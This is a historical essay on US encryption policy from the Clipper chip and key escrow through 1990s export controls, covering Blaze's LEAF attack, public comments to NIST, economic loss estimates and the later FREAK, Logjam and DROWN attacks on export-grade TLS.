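Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was the chip's best-known academic defender. *Encryption and Law Enforcement* (Denning 1994) described the problem mainly as the police saw it and drew partly on private conversations with people in the FBI. She and Miles Smid of NIST argued that wiretaps had been essential in cases of organised crime, drug trafficking, government corruption and terrorism, and that escrow would give the public a strong cipher while keeping lawful wiretaps possible.

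Most of their article is about preventing abuse. The people who programmed the chips could not act as escrow officers, and the escrow officers did not have decrypt processors. Computers generated the keys without showing them to anyone. Two people had to be present whenever someone opened a safe or programmed chips, and the agencies kept logs for the Justice Department to audit. Denning and Smid wrote that these measures were meant to make the risk of unauthorised access negligible, but did not assess how well they would work. Neither was a neutral observer, since Smid managed the escrow programme and Denning was one of the five outside reviewers of Skipjack.

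Their case is strongest when Clipper is compared with an ordinary telephone, since in 1993 anyone who could get at the wires could listen to a call. Clipper would have kept out thieves and business rivals, and the police would have needed the help of two more agencies after getting a court order. Podesta could therefore say that the chip strengthened the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Their case is weaker when Clipper is compared with the DES phone that AT&T had planned to sell. Clipper had a better cipher, but its owner had to trust the government with the key, and a customer who cared enough about privacy to spend $1,000 was likely to notice that.

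The obvious objection was that criminals would use something else. Podesta conceded that some would, especially people determined to avoid wiretaps, but he expected the "vast majority" of buyers to choose Clipper because it would be easy to use and widely sold. Supporters added that even a careful criminal has to call banks and suppliers, who would have Clipper phones. This argument was reasonable if the phones became common, since criminals do often talk on lines they know the police can tap. But if few ordinary people bought the phones, the police would gain almost nothing.

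### Blaze's false LEAF

Blaze and his colleague Steve Bellovin put a factual summary of an NSA briefing online, and the agency was pleased enough to invite Blaze to its headquarters. He came home with samples of a new card that plugged into a laptop and encrypted email and files. The card contained Capstone, a more elaborate version of the Clipper chip with the same LEAF. The NSA agreed that he could publish whatever he found.

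He wanted to know how the chips forced people to send a genuine LEAF. A receiving chip had the family key, so it could remove the outer layer. The contents were the serial number of a chip it had no information about and a session key encrypted with a unit key it did not have. It could check neither of these, only the checksum, which depended on the session key and other data that both chips had.

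A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values. A random string of 128 bits therefore has one chance in 65,536 of passing as a LEAF, and someone who keeps trying random strings will need 65,536 attempts on average. He can test them on his own card before he sends anything. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, measured about 38 thousandths of a second for each attempt:

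65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

With 60 cards working at once, the search would take less than 45 seconds. The recipient's card accepts the false LEAF and decrypts the message normally, so the recipient does not have to cooperate. An investigator who decrypts the same LEAF gets a random serial number and a meaningless key. The attack did not help anyone read other people's messages. Blaze observed that it arguably made the user safer, because it removed the government's ability to decrypt the user's messages.

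A delay of 42 minutes hardly matters for stored files or email. Blaze wrote a file-encryption program that ran the search in the background, so its user could mostly carry on working. The delay was far too long for a telephone call, and a cheat could not prepare a false LEAF in advance because the callers agreed on a new session key each time. Denning and Smid noted that AT&T's phone also had no external connection for testing LEAFs and timed out if it did not receive a valid one quickly.

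Denning and Smid replied that production models of the cards would count faulty LEAFs and pause or lock up after too many. Blaze had already considered such a counter. He thought it would be hard to make reliable, and that an enemy could disable someone's card by adding noise to the line. A 32-bit checksum would have worked better than the 16-bit one, because the average search on one of his cards would then have taken about five years. The LEAF had no spare room, but Blaze suggested dropping 16 bits of the encrypted session key, which the government could recover by trying all the possibilities. The flaw was embarrassing, and the New York Times put it at the top of the front page, but it could have been fixed with some redesign.

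No redesign could have stopped two people who both wanted to avoid escrow, because they could encrypt a message with ordinary software before giving it to the chip. NIST told the Senate subcommittee that nobody could detect this from the transmission. Investigators would find out only after obtaining the unit key and removing the Clipper layer. Denning and Smid were less concerned about such pairs, because these people could have avoided the chip altogether.

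### The public comments

NIST published the proposed standard in July 1993 and asked for comments. It received 320, according to its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994): 22 from government bodies, 22 from industry organisations and 276 from individuals. Nearly all the comments from industry and individuals were hostile, but 225 of those 298 came through the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had collected them by email. EFF (1993) told NIST of its own "strong opposition" and thanked its supporters for answering a "call for action".

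NIST counted how many people made each objection. The first five rows of the table are points that the EFF had also made.

| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the escrow system not announced | 19 | 213 |
| Secret cipher | 15 | 193 |
| Possible infringement of individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| Too early, before wider decisions on encryption policy | 8 | 181 |
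| No guarantee against a later ban on other encryption | 5 | 200 |
| Harm to American companies' sales abroad | 8 | 28 |
| Hardware less useful and economical than software | 4 | 7 |
| Criminals unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 |

Between 181 and 213 individuals made each of the EFF's points, but no more than 28 made each of the other three. Most of them were evidently repeating the EFF's message, so the counts reflect its mailing list more than public opinion. The industry column is better evidence because the organisations varied more in the points they raised. Most of them complained about the secret cipher and the missing details, and only one said that criminals would avoid the chip.

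The Commerce Secretary approved the standard in February 1994 with technical and editorial changes. In one of these, NIST required both callers to use the same session key, because an individual had pointed out that investigators might hear only one side of a conversation if the keys differed.

### Why it failed

AT&T's phone was the only full product built around the chip, and the Justice Department was the only significant buyer. The poor sales are weak evidence of how customers felt about escrow, because AT&T had withdrawn the DES version and nobody knows how many people would have paid $1,000 for an encrypted phone without escrow. NIST told the Senate subcommittee that demand for encryption had always been limited and that the government made most of the purchases. Blaze's attack is a poor explanation for the low sales because it hardly worked on telephones.

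The cipher's secrecy was a more serious handicap. Denning and her fellow reviewers could vouch for Skipjack, but buyers had to take their word for it, whereas mathematicians everywhere had spent years looking for flaws in DES. The suspicion that Skipjack had a hidden weakness seems to have been wrong. The NSA published it on 24 June 1998, too late to help the chip, and Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* describes the cipher as one that people believe to be good. The secrecy might not have lasted anyway. NIST estimated that a specialised laboratory could open the chip in one to four years by spending $1 million to $4 million.

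Secrecy also made encryption expensive. A programmed chip initially cost $26, and a manufacturer had to design its product around it. Software could do the same job on a computer the customer already owned, and an extra copy cost almost nothing. The government could not release Clipper as software, because users could have extracted Skipjack or removed the part that sent the LEAF. NIST set up a working group with industry to look for a solution, and in June 1994 it expected the research to take at least another two or three years. It estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. The scheme needed a mass market to make financial sense, because with 5,000 phones in use, the running cost would have been $3,200 a year for each phone.

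Foreign customers were unlikely to provide a market, because the American government would hold the keys to their phones and the NSA's job was to intercept foreign communications. NIST did not expect foreign governments to buy much. It had more hope of private customers who did not think American intelligence would target them, such as a pay-television company that wanted to stop people watching without paying. Such a company might have accepted escrow, but it could hardly support a worldwide market for secure telephones. Easier export was therefore worth less to manufacturers than it first appeared.

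Anyone who disliked these terms could use free software. PGP already encrypted email, and partly in response to Clipper, programmers released Nautilus and PGPfone, which encrypted voice calls between computers. These programs were awkward to use and did not compete directly with a box that plugged into a desk telephone. But they made it much harder for Clipper to become the normal way to protect messages and files on a computer, which the Capstone cards were meant to do.

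Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the end of escrow, but that it would probably have failed anyway. He mainly blames the cost of hardware and the danger of keeping a growing collection of keys that spies and criminals would want to steal. The hardware explanation is convincing because it applies even to customers who trusted the government completely. The collection of keys never grew large enough for anyone to test the safeguards. The objection that criminals wouldn't use the chip explains less about its sales, since honest customers had no reason to care, but it weakened the argument for spending public money on the scheme.

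The EFF considers the proposal dead by 1996. By then the administration had turned to other forms of escrow under the name "key recovery". A group of leading cryptographers criticised key recovery in a 1997 report on its risks. NIST had told the Senate subcommittee that the Clipper standard should remain in effect no matter how few private customers adopted it. The standard was not withdrawn until 19 October 2015, according to a notice on the archived copy of NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994).

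Police wiretaps continued to work in the years that followed. Blaze found in the official report for 2010 that investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. He thinks this was because a message has to be readable somewhere, usually on a computer or phone, and investigators learned to search or break into those devices. The figures cover only wiretaps that police carried out, so they would miss any case in which police expected encryption and did not try. They also predate 2014, when Apple and Google announced stronger encryption on their phones and the FBI again complained that it was being locked out.

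## Weakened export versions and what they cost, 1992–2016

Few manufacturers took up the government's offer of easier export for products with escrowed keys. Companies that wanted to sell encryption abroad mostly relied on an older concession, which since 1992 had let them quickly export mass-market programs with keys no longer than 40 bits.

### The 40-bit arrangement

The concession came out of talks between the NSA and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Representative Mel Levine of California had introduced a bill to allow the export of any encryption program already on general sale, and Reason's *Code Words* (1992) describes the deal as the NSA's compromise. A post to the pem-dev mailing list on 23 June 1992 reported that the talks had collapsed at about the time the public heard of them, but the two sides reached an agreement on 17 July.

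The State Department would now approve mass-market programs for export if they encrypted with RC2 or RC4, two symmetric ciphers owned by RSA Data Security, and used keys of at most 40 bits. Officials reviewed these programs in 7 or 15 days and then passed control of them to the Commerce Department. Exported mass-market software still could not use DES, which had a 56-bit key. Companies that wanted to use another cipher had to ask for permission case by case. The industry could meet the NSA twice a year to request looser rules.

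Critics immediately said 40-bit keys were too short. Garfinkel, in *NSA allows encryption*, reported an estimate that a computer running 100 million instructions a second could break one in a year. Avadis Tevanian, who ran system software at the computer maker NeXT, thought a few hundred of his company's workstations could do it in a day, which assumes each ran at about the same speed as that computer. Jim Bidzos, whose company owned the ciphers, expected the main threat to come from engineers using their employers' computers at night without permission. Eugene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, inferred that the NSA either wanted encryption to be difficult and expensive to use or had chosen something it knew how to break.

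NeXT had developed its own system, Fast Elliptic Encryption, which was considerably stronger than 40-bit RC4, and Garfinkel thought the company was now unlikely to get permission to export it. RSA Data Security benefited, because any manufacturer that wanted quick approval had to use one of its ciphers.

### Two editions or one

Software companies could sell an edition with strong encryption to Americans and a weaker one to everyone else. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history that argues against restrictions on encryption, names Apple, Microsoft and Lotus among the companies that made separate foreign versions, some with weaker encryption and others with none. Many smaller companies could not afford the extra programming, testing and customer support that a second edition required, so they sold the weak edition to everyone, including Americans who could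 legally have bought something better. Michael Froomkin wrote in *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996) that the export controls were probably slowing the spread of encryption inside the United States.

Netscape released two editions of its web browser. It had designed the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) protocol to encrypt the connection between a browser and a website so that customers could send credit card numbers safely. SSL uses public-key encryption to agree on a symmetric key, then encrypts the data with that key. The international edition used weaker encryption at both stages.

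| | US edition | International edition |
|---|---|---|
| RSA public key | typically 1,024 bits or more | 512 bits |
| Symmetric key | 128 bits | 40 bits |

Americans had to go through extra steps to download the US edition, and many of them settled for the international one.

The two editions also had to work with each other. At the start of an SSL connection, the browser sends a list of the cipher suites (combinations of algorithms and key lengths) it can use, and the server picks one. A bank in Chicago with a full-strength server also had to accept export-grade suites if it wanted customers in Paris, and those customers got 40-bit encryption regardless of the bank's software. Programmers therefore built export-grade encryption into servers all over the world, including American ones that nobody intended to export.

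In SSL version 2, an export-grade suite could use a 128-bit cipher with most of the key exposed. The browser generated a 128-bit key, sent 88 bits unencrypted and encrypted the other 40 with the server's public key, so an eavesdropper had to guess only 40 bits. The program needed all the code for strong encryption plus extra code to weaken it, and this extra code later caused problems of its own.

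As a compromise, Lotus gave the international edition of Notes, its email and document program, a longer key than the 40-bit rule allowed, but attached part of the key to each message in a form that only the NSA could decrypt. The NSA then had to search only for the rest of the key, while a thief or business rival had to search for all of it. This protected messages from ordinary criminals better than Netscape's international edition did. But as with Clipper, foreign customers had to accept that the American government had special access, and anyone who stole the NSA's private key would have had the same access to messages from every copy of Notes sold abroad.

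### How quickly the keys fell

The 1992 estimate went out of date quickly. By 1996 the MIT student's computer needed only 15 days. Twenty years after that, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016), in *DROWN*, tested 515 million keys a second on a graphics card that cost $400:

2^40 keys ÷ 515 million keys a second ≈ 2,135 seconds, or about 36 minutes

| Date | Machine | Time to search for a 40-bit key |
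|---|---|---|
| 1992 (estimate) | One computer running 100 million instructions a second | About a year |
| 1996 | One $83,000 graphics computer | 15 days |
| 2016 | One $400 graphics card | 36 minutes |

The programs were not identical, so the times are only roughly comparable. Each is the time needed to break one key. SSL makes a new symmetric key for each session, so in 1996 a thief with the student's computer would have needed up to 15 days to read a single customer's order. Stealing card numbers this way made little sense when he could find them in a restaurant's rubbish, but a company's merger plans or a government's messages might have been worth the effort.

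Opponents of the controls broke keys in public to show how weak the keys were. In 1995 they broke the 40-bit key of a Netscape session. In 1997 volunteers pooled their computers over the Internet and took months to find a 56-bit DES key in a contest set up by RSA Data Security. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine with custom chips designed only to test DES keys, and it found one in days.

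The DES results mattered more than the Netscape one. Everyone who had done the arithmetic in 1992 knew that a search could find 40-bit keys, but 56-bit keys were far harder to find, and officials had continued to treat DES as strong enough to need control. A private group with a modest budget had now done what people in the 1970s had expected only governments to do. The administration relaxed its controls on 56-bit products in the same year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The demonstrations established what a search cost, so a buyer could decide whether anyone would spend that much to read his messages, but they did not show that criminals were running such searches.

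### Estimates of lost business

Software companies said the controls were costing them a lot of money, and they had grounds for concern. Reason magazine reported in 1992 that American firms made more than half their sales to foreign customers. A foreign bank choosing between a 40-bit American product and a 128-bit product from another country would probably choose the 128-bit one if the two were otherwise equal.

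It is much harder to say how much business US companies lost. The best-known figure comes from the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank that in 1998 projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over the next five years, or $7 billion to $19 billion a year. Kehl and her co-authors quote its conclusion that the controls were "indefensible". In 1992, the Software Publishers Association had forecast that annual sales of all encryption software could pass $5 billion within five years. Even the low end of the institute's range is higher than that, so the institute was presumably counting other products that customers would not buy without strong encryption, or expecting the market to grow much faster.

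A single sale shows how much depends on such choices. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt wants a $1 million computer system, including $10,000 of encryption software, and will not accept 40-bit keys. American firms lose $10,000 if the bank buys only the encryption from a Swiss manufacturer, but $1 million if it buys the whole system from a German one. Anyone estimating total losses has to guess how many customers are like the bank, which option they will choose, and how quickly demand for encryption will grow. Small changes in these guesses can produce a range from $35 billion to $95 billion.

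The National Research Council's 1996 study gave only a minimum for the losses, which was far lower than the projection. The two estimates are compatible because the minimum leaves out lost sales that nobody can trace to the controls, such as those to customers who never asked an American company for a price, and the projection tries to include them.

Even an accurate count of lost sales would not measure the cost to the United States as a whole. The Congressional Research Service (2000) pointed out in a paper on the economics of export controls that the proper measure is the lost gains from trade. If the manufacturer that lost the $1 million sale used the same engineers and factory to make something worth $900,000, the country lost only about $100,000. The industry had no reason to make this distinction when it lobbied Congress.

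The institute's projection can no longer be checked. It forecast losses up to about 2003 if the policy continued, but the government gave up most of the controls in January 2000, before most of the predicted losses could occur. People who cite the projection as money that American companies actually lost are misreading it.

In 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that some American companies believed they would suffer badly if they missed the early stage of the market. The agencies also said that export sales could rise significantly if companies could export stronger algorithms, in some cases "by orders of magnitude". The NSA supported the controls, so it had no interest in exaggerating the harm they did. But a company that sells $50,000 of encryption abroad could increase its sales a hundredfold and still take in only $5 million, so the phrase is little help in estimating total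 sales.

Some work did move abroad. PGP is a documented case, with foreign work on version 2.0 and later Dutch sales of the scanned edition. The controls added an expensive step to producing the scanned edition and moved some business to the Netherlands, but Americans had still written that program. Other companies threatened to develop encryption overseas, but these threats are weak evidence because a company asking for a licence risked nothing by making one.

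### FREAK

The government stopped requiring export-grade encryption around 2000, but programmers left it in their software. Removing it might have cut off customers with old browsers, and keeping it seemed harmless because new browsers never requested it. SSL developed into Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web addresses beginning with "https", and the export-grade suites were carried over. In 2015 and 2016 researchers found ways to attack up-to-date software through each of the three things the export rules had weakened: RSA keys, Diffie-Hellman (another way of agreeing on keys), and symmetric keys.

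Karthikeyan Bhargavan at INRIA, a French research institute, and his colleagues found the RSA attack, called FREAK, and announced it on 3 March 2015. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues had been testing how popular TLS programs tracked the sequence of messages that each type of connection requires, as *A Messy State of the Union* describes. Some browsers accepted a message that did not belong in the sequence they had started.

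Suppose a customer is connecting to a bank over the wireless network in a café, and an attacker controls the network. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The customer's browser asks the bank's server for a connection with a normal RSA key.
2. The attacker changes the request so that it asks for an export-grade key.
3. The server still supports old browsers, so it sends a 512-bit RSA key, signed with its normal key to prove that it comes from the bank.
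4. The browser never asked for an export-grade key and should reject it. Because of the bug, it accepts the key and uses it to encrypt the secret from which both sides will calculate their symmetric key.
5. The attacker, who has split the 512-bit number into its two primes, decrypts the secret. He can now read everything the customer and the bank send each other, and change it.

Factoring a 512-bit number takes hours or days, too long to do while a web page loads. But servers generally reused the same export-grade key for many connections, so an attacker could factor it in advance and use the primes repeatedly. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers cracked the key for the NSA's website this way for about $100. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who coordinated the disclosure, gives his account in *Attack of the week* (2015).

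Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the Internet for servers that would supply an export-grade RSA key. On the day of the announcement, 36.7 per cent of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates would supply one, as would 26.3 per cent of all HTTPS servers and 9.6 per cent of those at the million most popular domain names. An attack also needed a browser with the bug. Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android phones had it, while Firefox and Chrome on Windows did not.

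The first figure fell to 6.5 per cent in about a week. Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability* quotes Green's finding that most of the vulnerable sites belonged to content distribution networks, companies such as Akamai that run servers for many websites, so a few companies could fix many servers at once. The share among the million most popular domains fell only to 8.5 per cent, presumably because so many of their owners had to act separately. On 10 March the websites of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and MIT still accepted export-grade keys.

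### Logjam

Two months later, a group that included several of the same researchers announced Logjam, an attack on the key exchange method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. Diffie-Hellman lets two strangers agree on a secret number while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose Chicago and Paris openly agree to use the numbers 11 and 2. Chicago secretly picks 3, raises 2 to the power 3 and sends the result, 8. Paris secretly picks 4, raises 2 to the power 4 to get 16, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5. Chicago then raises 5 to the power 3 to get 125, and Paris raises 8 to the power 4 to get 4,096. Both divide by 11 and get the same remainder, 4, which is their shared secret. The eavesdropper has seen 11, 2, 8 and 5, but would have to work out one of the secret powers to find it. With a large enough prime in place of 11, nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time.

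The export rules had limited the Diffie-Hellman prime to 512 bits. In Logjam, as in FREAK, the attacker changes the browser's request to ask for the export-grade version, and the server replies with a signed 512-bit prime. The signature does not cover the name of the cipher suite, so the attacker can relabel the reply as normal Diffie-Hellman, and the short prime is the browser's only sign that something is wrong. Logjam used a flaw in the protocol itself, so even a browser that followed the protocol correctly was vulnerable, whereas FREAK depended on a programming mistake in some browsers.

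The attacker now has to find a secret power before the browser gives up on the connection. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, used the fact that most of this calculation depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that part once and reuse the result against every server with the same prime. Software makers had built standard primes into their programs to save effort, and a single prime from the Apache web server accounted for 82 per cent of the vulnerable sites among the million most popular. A second prime brought the total to 92 per cent.

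The preliminary calculation for each prime took the researchers a week. The first stages took about 18 hours on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores, and the most demanding stage took another five days on a cluster of 36 computers. After that, they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds on one powerful server. Most browsers would not normally wait that long, but the researchers could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending it harmless warning messages.

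The researchers found that 8.4 per cent of HTTPS sites among the top million would accept export-grade Diffie-Hellman. For servers with certificates that browsers trusted, they reported 3.4 per cent in one place and 4.9 per cent in another. Major browsers responded by refusing short primes. The researchers also argued that a government could probably break some 1,024-bit primes in common use. Those primes were longer than the export rules had allowed, so that weakness was not a legacy of the controls.

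### DROWN

DROWN, announced in March 2016, worked even if the victim's browser refused weak keys. An attacker could record a well-encrypted connection between modern programs and decrypt it later by exploiting a server that still supported SSL version 2, Netscape's protocol from the 1990s. Experts had known for 20 years that this version was insecure, but administrators saw little danger in leaving it switched on because current browsers did not use it.

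The attack works when the server uses the same RSA key for the old protocol as for the new one. The attacker records about 1,000 connections, each beginning with a secret the browser encrypted with the server's public key. He alters one of these secrets and sends it to the server as if he were opening an SSL version 2 connection with an export-grade cipher. The server decrypts it, calculates a symmetric key from the result, and replies with a message encrypted with that key. If the decrypted text has the wrong format, the server uses random numbers instead, so that its reply does not reveal the problem.

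That precaution would have worked with a long key. But with an export-grade cipher, only 40 bits of the key are secret, so the attacker can try every possibility until he finds the key the server used. From this he can tell whether his altered message had the right format, and if it did, he learns part of its contents. He uses what he has learned to choose the next alteration. After about 40,000 connections to the server, he can decrypt one of the 1,000 recorded sessions, which may contain a password. Aviram and colleagues did this in under eight hours on computers rented from Amazon for $440.

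Researchers found that 33 per cent of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable, although only 17 per cent supported SSL version 2. The other vulnerable servers shared an RSA key with a machine that did support it, often an organisation's mail server. An administrator could therefore disable SSL version 2 on a website and still leave its visitors exposed.

| Attack | All HTTPS servers | Servers with browser-trusted certificates | Top million domains |
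|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam, early 2015 | No figure | 3.4% or 4.9% | 8.4% |
| DROWN, early 2016 | 33% | 22% | 25% |

A quicker version of DROWN took less than a minute on an ordinary computer and worked against 26 per cent of HTTPS servers. It exploited bugs in the 1998 to early 2015 releases of OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many servers relied on. One bug was in the code for export-grade keys. The server should have accepted a partly unencrypted key only for an export-grade cipher, but it also accepted one for full-strength ciphers, which let an attacker find the key a piece at a time with almost no searching. OpenSSL also let an attacker choose an export-grade cipher that the administrator had disabled.

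These vulnerabilities are better evidence of harm than the sales projections, because researchers carried out the attacks and counted the vulnerable servers. They are not evidence of theft, since the researchers who found DROWN knew of nobody who had used it before they announced it, and the known harm was the work of repairing millions of servers and many browsers. The export controls were only part of the cause. FREAK also required a browser bug, Logjam an incomplete signature, and DROWN a reused key and a protocol that administrators should have switched off years earlier. But without the export-grade suites, FREAK and Logjam would have had no weak key to exploit, and the general version of DROWN would have been far too slow to use.

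## Whom the export controls stopped and whom they did not

Opponents argued that the export controls did all this damage and achieved almost nothing. Kehl and colleagues repeat the argument, saying that foreign encryption was readily available and that there was little evidence the controls were meeting their goals.

The export controls largely failed to stop people who made an effort to get strong encryption. A smuggler in Rotterdam who wanted to encrypt his email could download PGP, and a large government could design its own ciphers. But most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and the controls weakened that encryption. Whether the controls worked therefore depends largely on how many of American intelligence's targets made the effort to get something stronger.

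### Encryption products made abroad

Trusted Information Systems (TIS), an American computer security company, began counting the world's encryption products in April 1993. Its president, Stephen Walker, took the results to Congress, and critics of the controls cited them widely. The count, which included American products, had reached 1,181 by March 1996 and 1,619 when TIS stopped in December 1997. Of those 1,619 products, 656 came from 29 foreign countries.

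*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a report for George Washington University, updated the foreign part of the list. It identified 805 products from 35 countries, led by Britain with 139 and Germany with 104. At least 167, about one in five, offered ciphers designed for longer keys than DES, such as Triple DES and IDEA. Many of the others still used DES.

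The researchers posted requests on mailing lists, went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and found most of the new products by searching the web. Their count therefore depends on how hard they searched as well as on what was for sale. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six because the researchers found five products from a single company, which had existed since 1996. They updated only some of the older entries, so the list may include products that were no longer on sale.

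Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, the company that sold PGP. The authors had a motive to count generously, but they listed the products and manufacturers in appendices, so readers could check them.

The quality of the products is a bigger problem for the critics' case than the number. TIS had brochures for everything on its list but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves. When the National Research Council read some of the brochures and manuals, it found serious mistakes. An Israeli product came with a "super-password" supplied by the manufacturer. A Danish one used DES but made its owner type the key as eight letters, digits or punctuation marks. An owner who typed only lower-case letters had 26 choices for each of the eight characters.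 If the MIT student's computer could test these keys as fast as it tested 40-bit ones, the search would have been short:

26^8 ≈ 209 billion keys ÷ 830,000 keys a second ≈ 252,000 seconds, or about 3 days

The same computer needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key. A customer who chose the Danish product over a 40-bit American one because DES was stronger could have ended up with less protection.

American manufacturers made similar mistakes. An amateur reviewer for *Macworld* tested eight popular American programs and got into the protected files of four in less than two hours. The Council had no reason to think that American stand-alone encryption programs were any better on average than foreign ones, and Hoffman and his co-authors also judged the two comparable. A foreigner who wanted strong encryption could find it, but he had to know enough to choose a good product and use it properly.

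### Criminals and wiretaps

Export controls did not stop American drug dealers from using strong encryption, since they could legally buy it at home. Officials nevertheless cited crime as a reason to restrict encryption at home and abroad. They said gangs, terrorists and child pornographers were already using it to hide evidence, but they would not list the cases in which encryption had obstructed an investigation.

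Dorothy Denning, who had defended the Clipper chip, tried to find such cases by interviewing law enforcement officials and searching news reports. Her co-author was William Baugh of Science Applications International Corporation, a government contractor. Denning and Baugh (1997) explained in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the National Strategy Information Center had invited them to do the study for a working group on organised crime, defining the problem and assessing how encryption was likely to affect such crime. Denning stepped back from her earlier position, though many people had expected her to call for tighter restrictions.

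The published version, Denning and Baugh (1998), in *Encryption and Evolving Technologies*, concentrates on criminal investigations and leaves aside foreign intelligence, which the export controls were mainly meant to protect. A collection of cases can show that some criminals used encryption, but not how common this was, because people remember and report the investigations in which encryption caused trouble, and nobody collects the ones in which it never came up.

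Criminals used codes long before they had computers. *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace* cites an April 1970 FBI bulletin that described several cases in which police had to break a code to get evidence or prevent a crime. The codes were fairly simple substitution ciphers, in which each letter or word stands for another. PGP gave criminals who chose to use it a cipher that a police laboratory could not break.

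Few wiretap targets seem to have used encryption, at least on the telephone. According to official figures that Matt Blaze examined, investigators hardly ever met encryption on a wiretap even in 2010, a decade after the government gave up most of the controls. If so few targets used encryption when it was free and legal to export, the controls can hardly have been what kept most of them from using it in the 1990s.

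### Foreign governments and companies

Foreign governments were the most important targets of American intelligence, and the controls had no effect on the most powerful of them. The National Research Council reported that major powers designed their own ciphers, some of which were unbreakable in practice. Large corporations could also develop their own encryption if the stakes were high enough. Poorer governments and smaller companies were more likely to buy it.

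American export law could not stop Libya from buying encryption equipment abroad. After a bomb killed an American soldier in a Berlin disco in 1986, American officials revealed that they had deciphered Libyan messages about the attack. According to press reports cited by the National Research Council, Libya then changed its codes and bought advanced equipment from a Swiss company.

But a foreign machine was not necessarily secure. Daniel Bernstein recounts in *The sins of the 90s* (cr.yp.to blog, 2024) that the CIA secretly took part in buying Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer, in 1970, and that American intelligence sabotaged the encryption the company sold. The Council does not name Libya's supplier, so its account does not show whether Libya bought from Crypto AG. If a government could not get an American machine and bought a sabotaged Swiss one, American intelligence gained from the sale,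 though someone counting foreign products from their brochures would have taken it as evidence that the controls had failed.

Many companies could get strong American encryption legally. The State Department generally granted licences to American-controlled firms abroad and to banks of any nationality, often for DES and sometimes for longer keys. These practices were unwritten, so manufacturers could not be sure in advance that a particular sale would qualify. The National Research Council heard of a multinational with customer support offices in China, where intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage. The export rules had hindered this because a Chinese company owned the site, so it did not easily qualify for a licence.

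Other companies bought from foreign manufacturers, some of which built their business on the weak encryption in American exports. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold 128-bit encryption to banks whose customers had 40-bit browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for Internet banking software, according to a Commerce Department advisory group that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a product that sent web traffic through its own 128-bit program instead of relying on the browser's encryption. A bank that bought it could protect customers who knew nothing about key lengths.

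American companies also had legal ways around the controls. A firm could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which then added its own. In 1996 RSA Data Security announced that it would help fund Chinese government scientists who were developing encryption software. The National Research Council noted that the resulting software might be stronger than anything the company could easily have exported.

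### The National Research Council's judgement

The National Research Council's 1996 study is the best public assessment of the controls because the committee that wrote it had access to classified information. Congress had told the Defense Department to request the study and directed the NSA and other defence agencies to cooperate fully. Kenneth Dam, a law professor and former deputy secretary of state, chaired the 16-member committee. Its members included Ann Caracristi, who had retired from the NSA; Martin Hellman, who had helped to invent public-key encryption; and people from AT&T, Citicorp and the computer industry.

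Thirteen of the 16 committee members had security clearances and received classified briefings. They concluded that the secret details mattered for specific decisions, such as how to treat a particular country, but were not needed to decide the general direction of policy. The committee published no classified version or annex. It acknowledged that it could not tell whether an agency had withheld something, but thought this unlikely because several members had worked with the agencies for years and heard nothing that contradicted their experience, and because the agencies had every reason to present their best case.

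The committee found that the controls had had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption around the world. It gave three connected reasons:

- The controls had clearly limited foreign sales of American products with encryption, which was the industry's main complaint.
- Very few foreign manufacturers sold general software with encryption built in, such as a word processor that could encrypt its own documents.
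- More than half of the world's sales of information technology came from the United States, so anything that held back American products affected a large part of the market.

The committee could reach this conclusion despite the hundreds of foreign products on the TIS list because foreign general-purpose software lacked built-in encryption. Most of the foreign products the committee considered were separate security programs or devices, which someone who wanted to encrypt a letter had to buy, learn to use and remember to run. The Commerce Department and the NSA had looked for general-purpose foreign software with encryption and found none. A foreign office that wanted popular software therefore usually bought an American program, which came with either 40-bit encryption or none.

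The National Research Council committee did not estimate how long the delay was and did not expect it to last. It thought that export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge, and that widespread private encryption was inevitable in the long run. Officials could still call the controls a success, since they had hoped only for delay. To prove them wrong, an opponent would have had to show that most of the people the NSA listened to were already using something like PGP.

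The committee found that the controls had worked to some degree, but it recommended that the government relax them in stages, without abolishing them, to give the intelligence agencies time to adjust. It also recommended that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption. It said Congress and the executive should develop encryption policy in public and pay more attention to what customers wanted.

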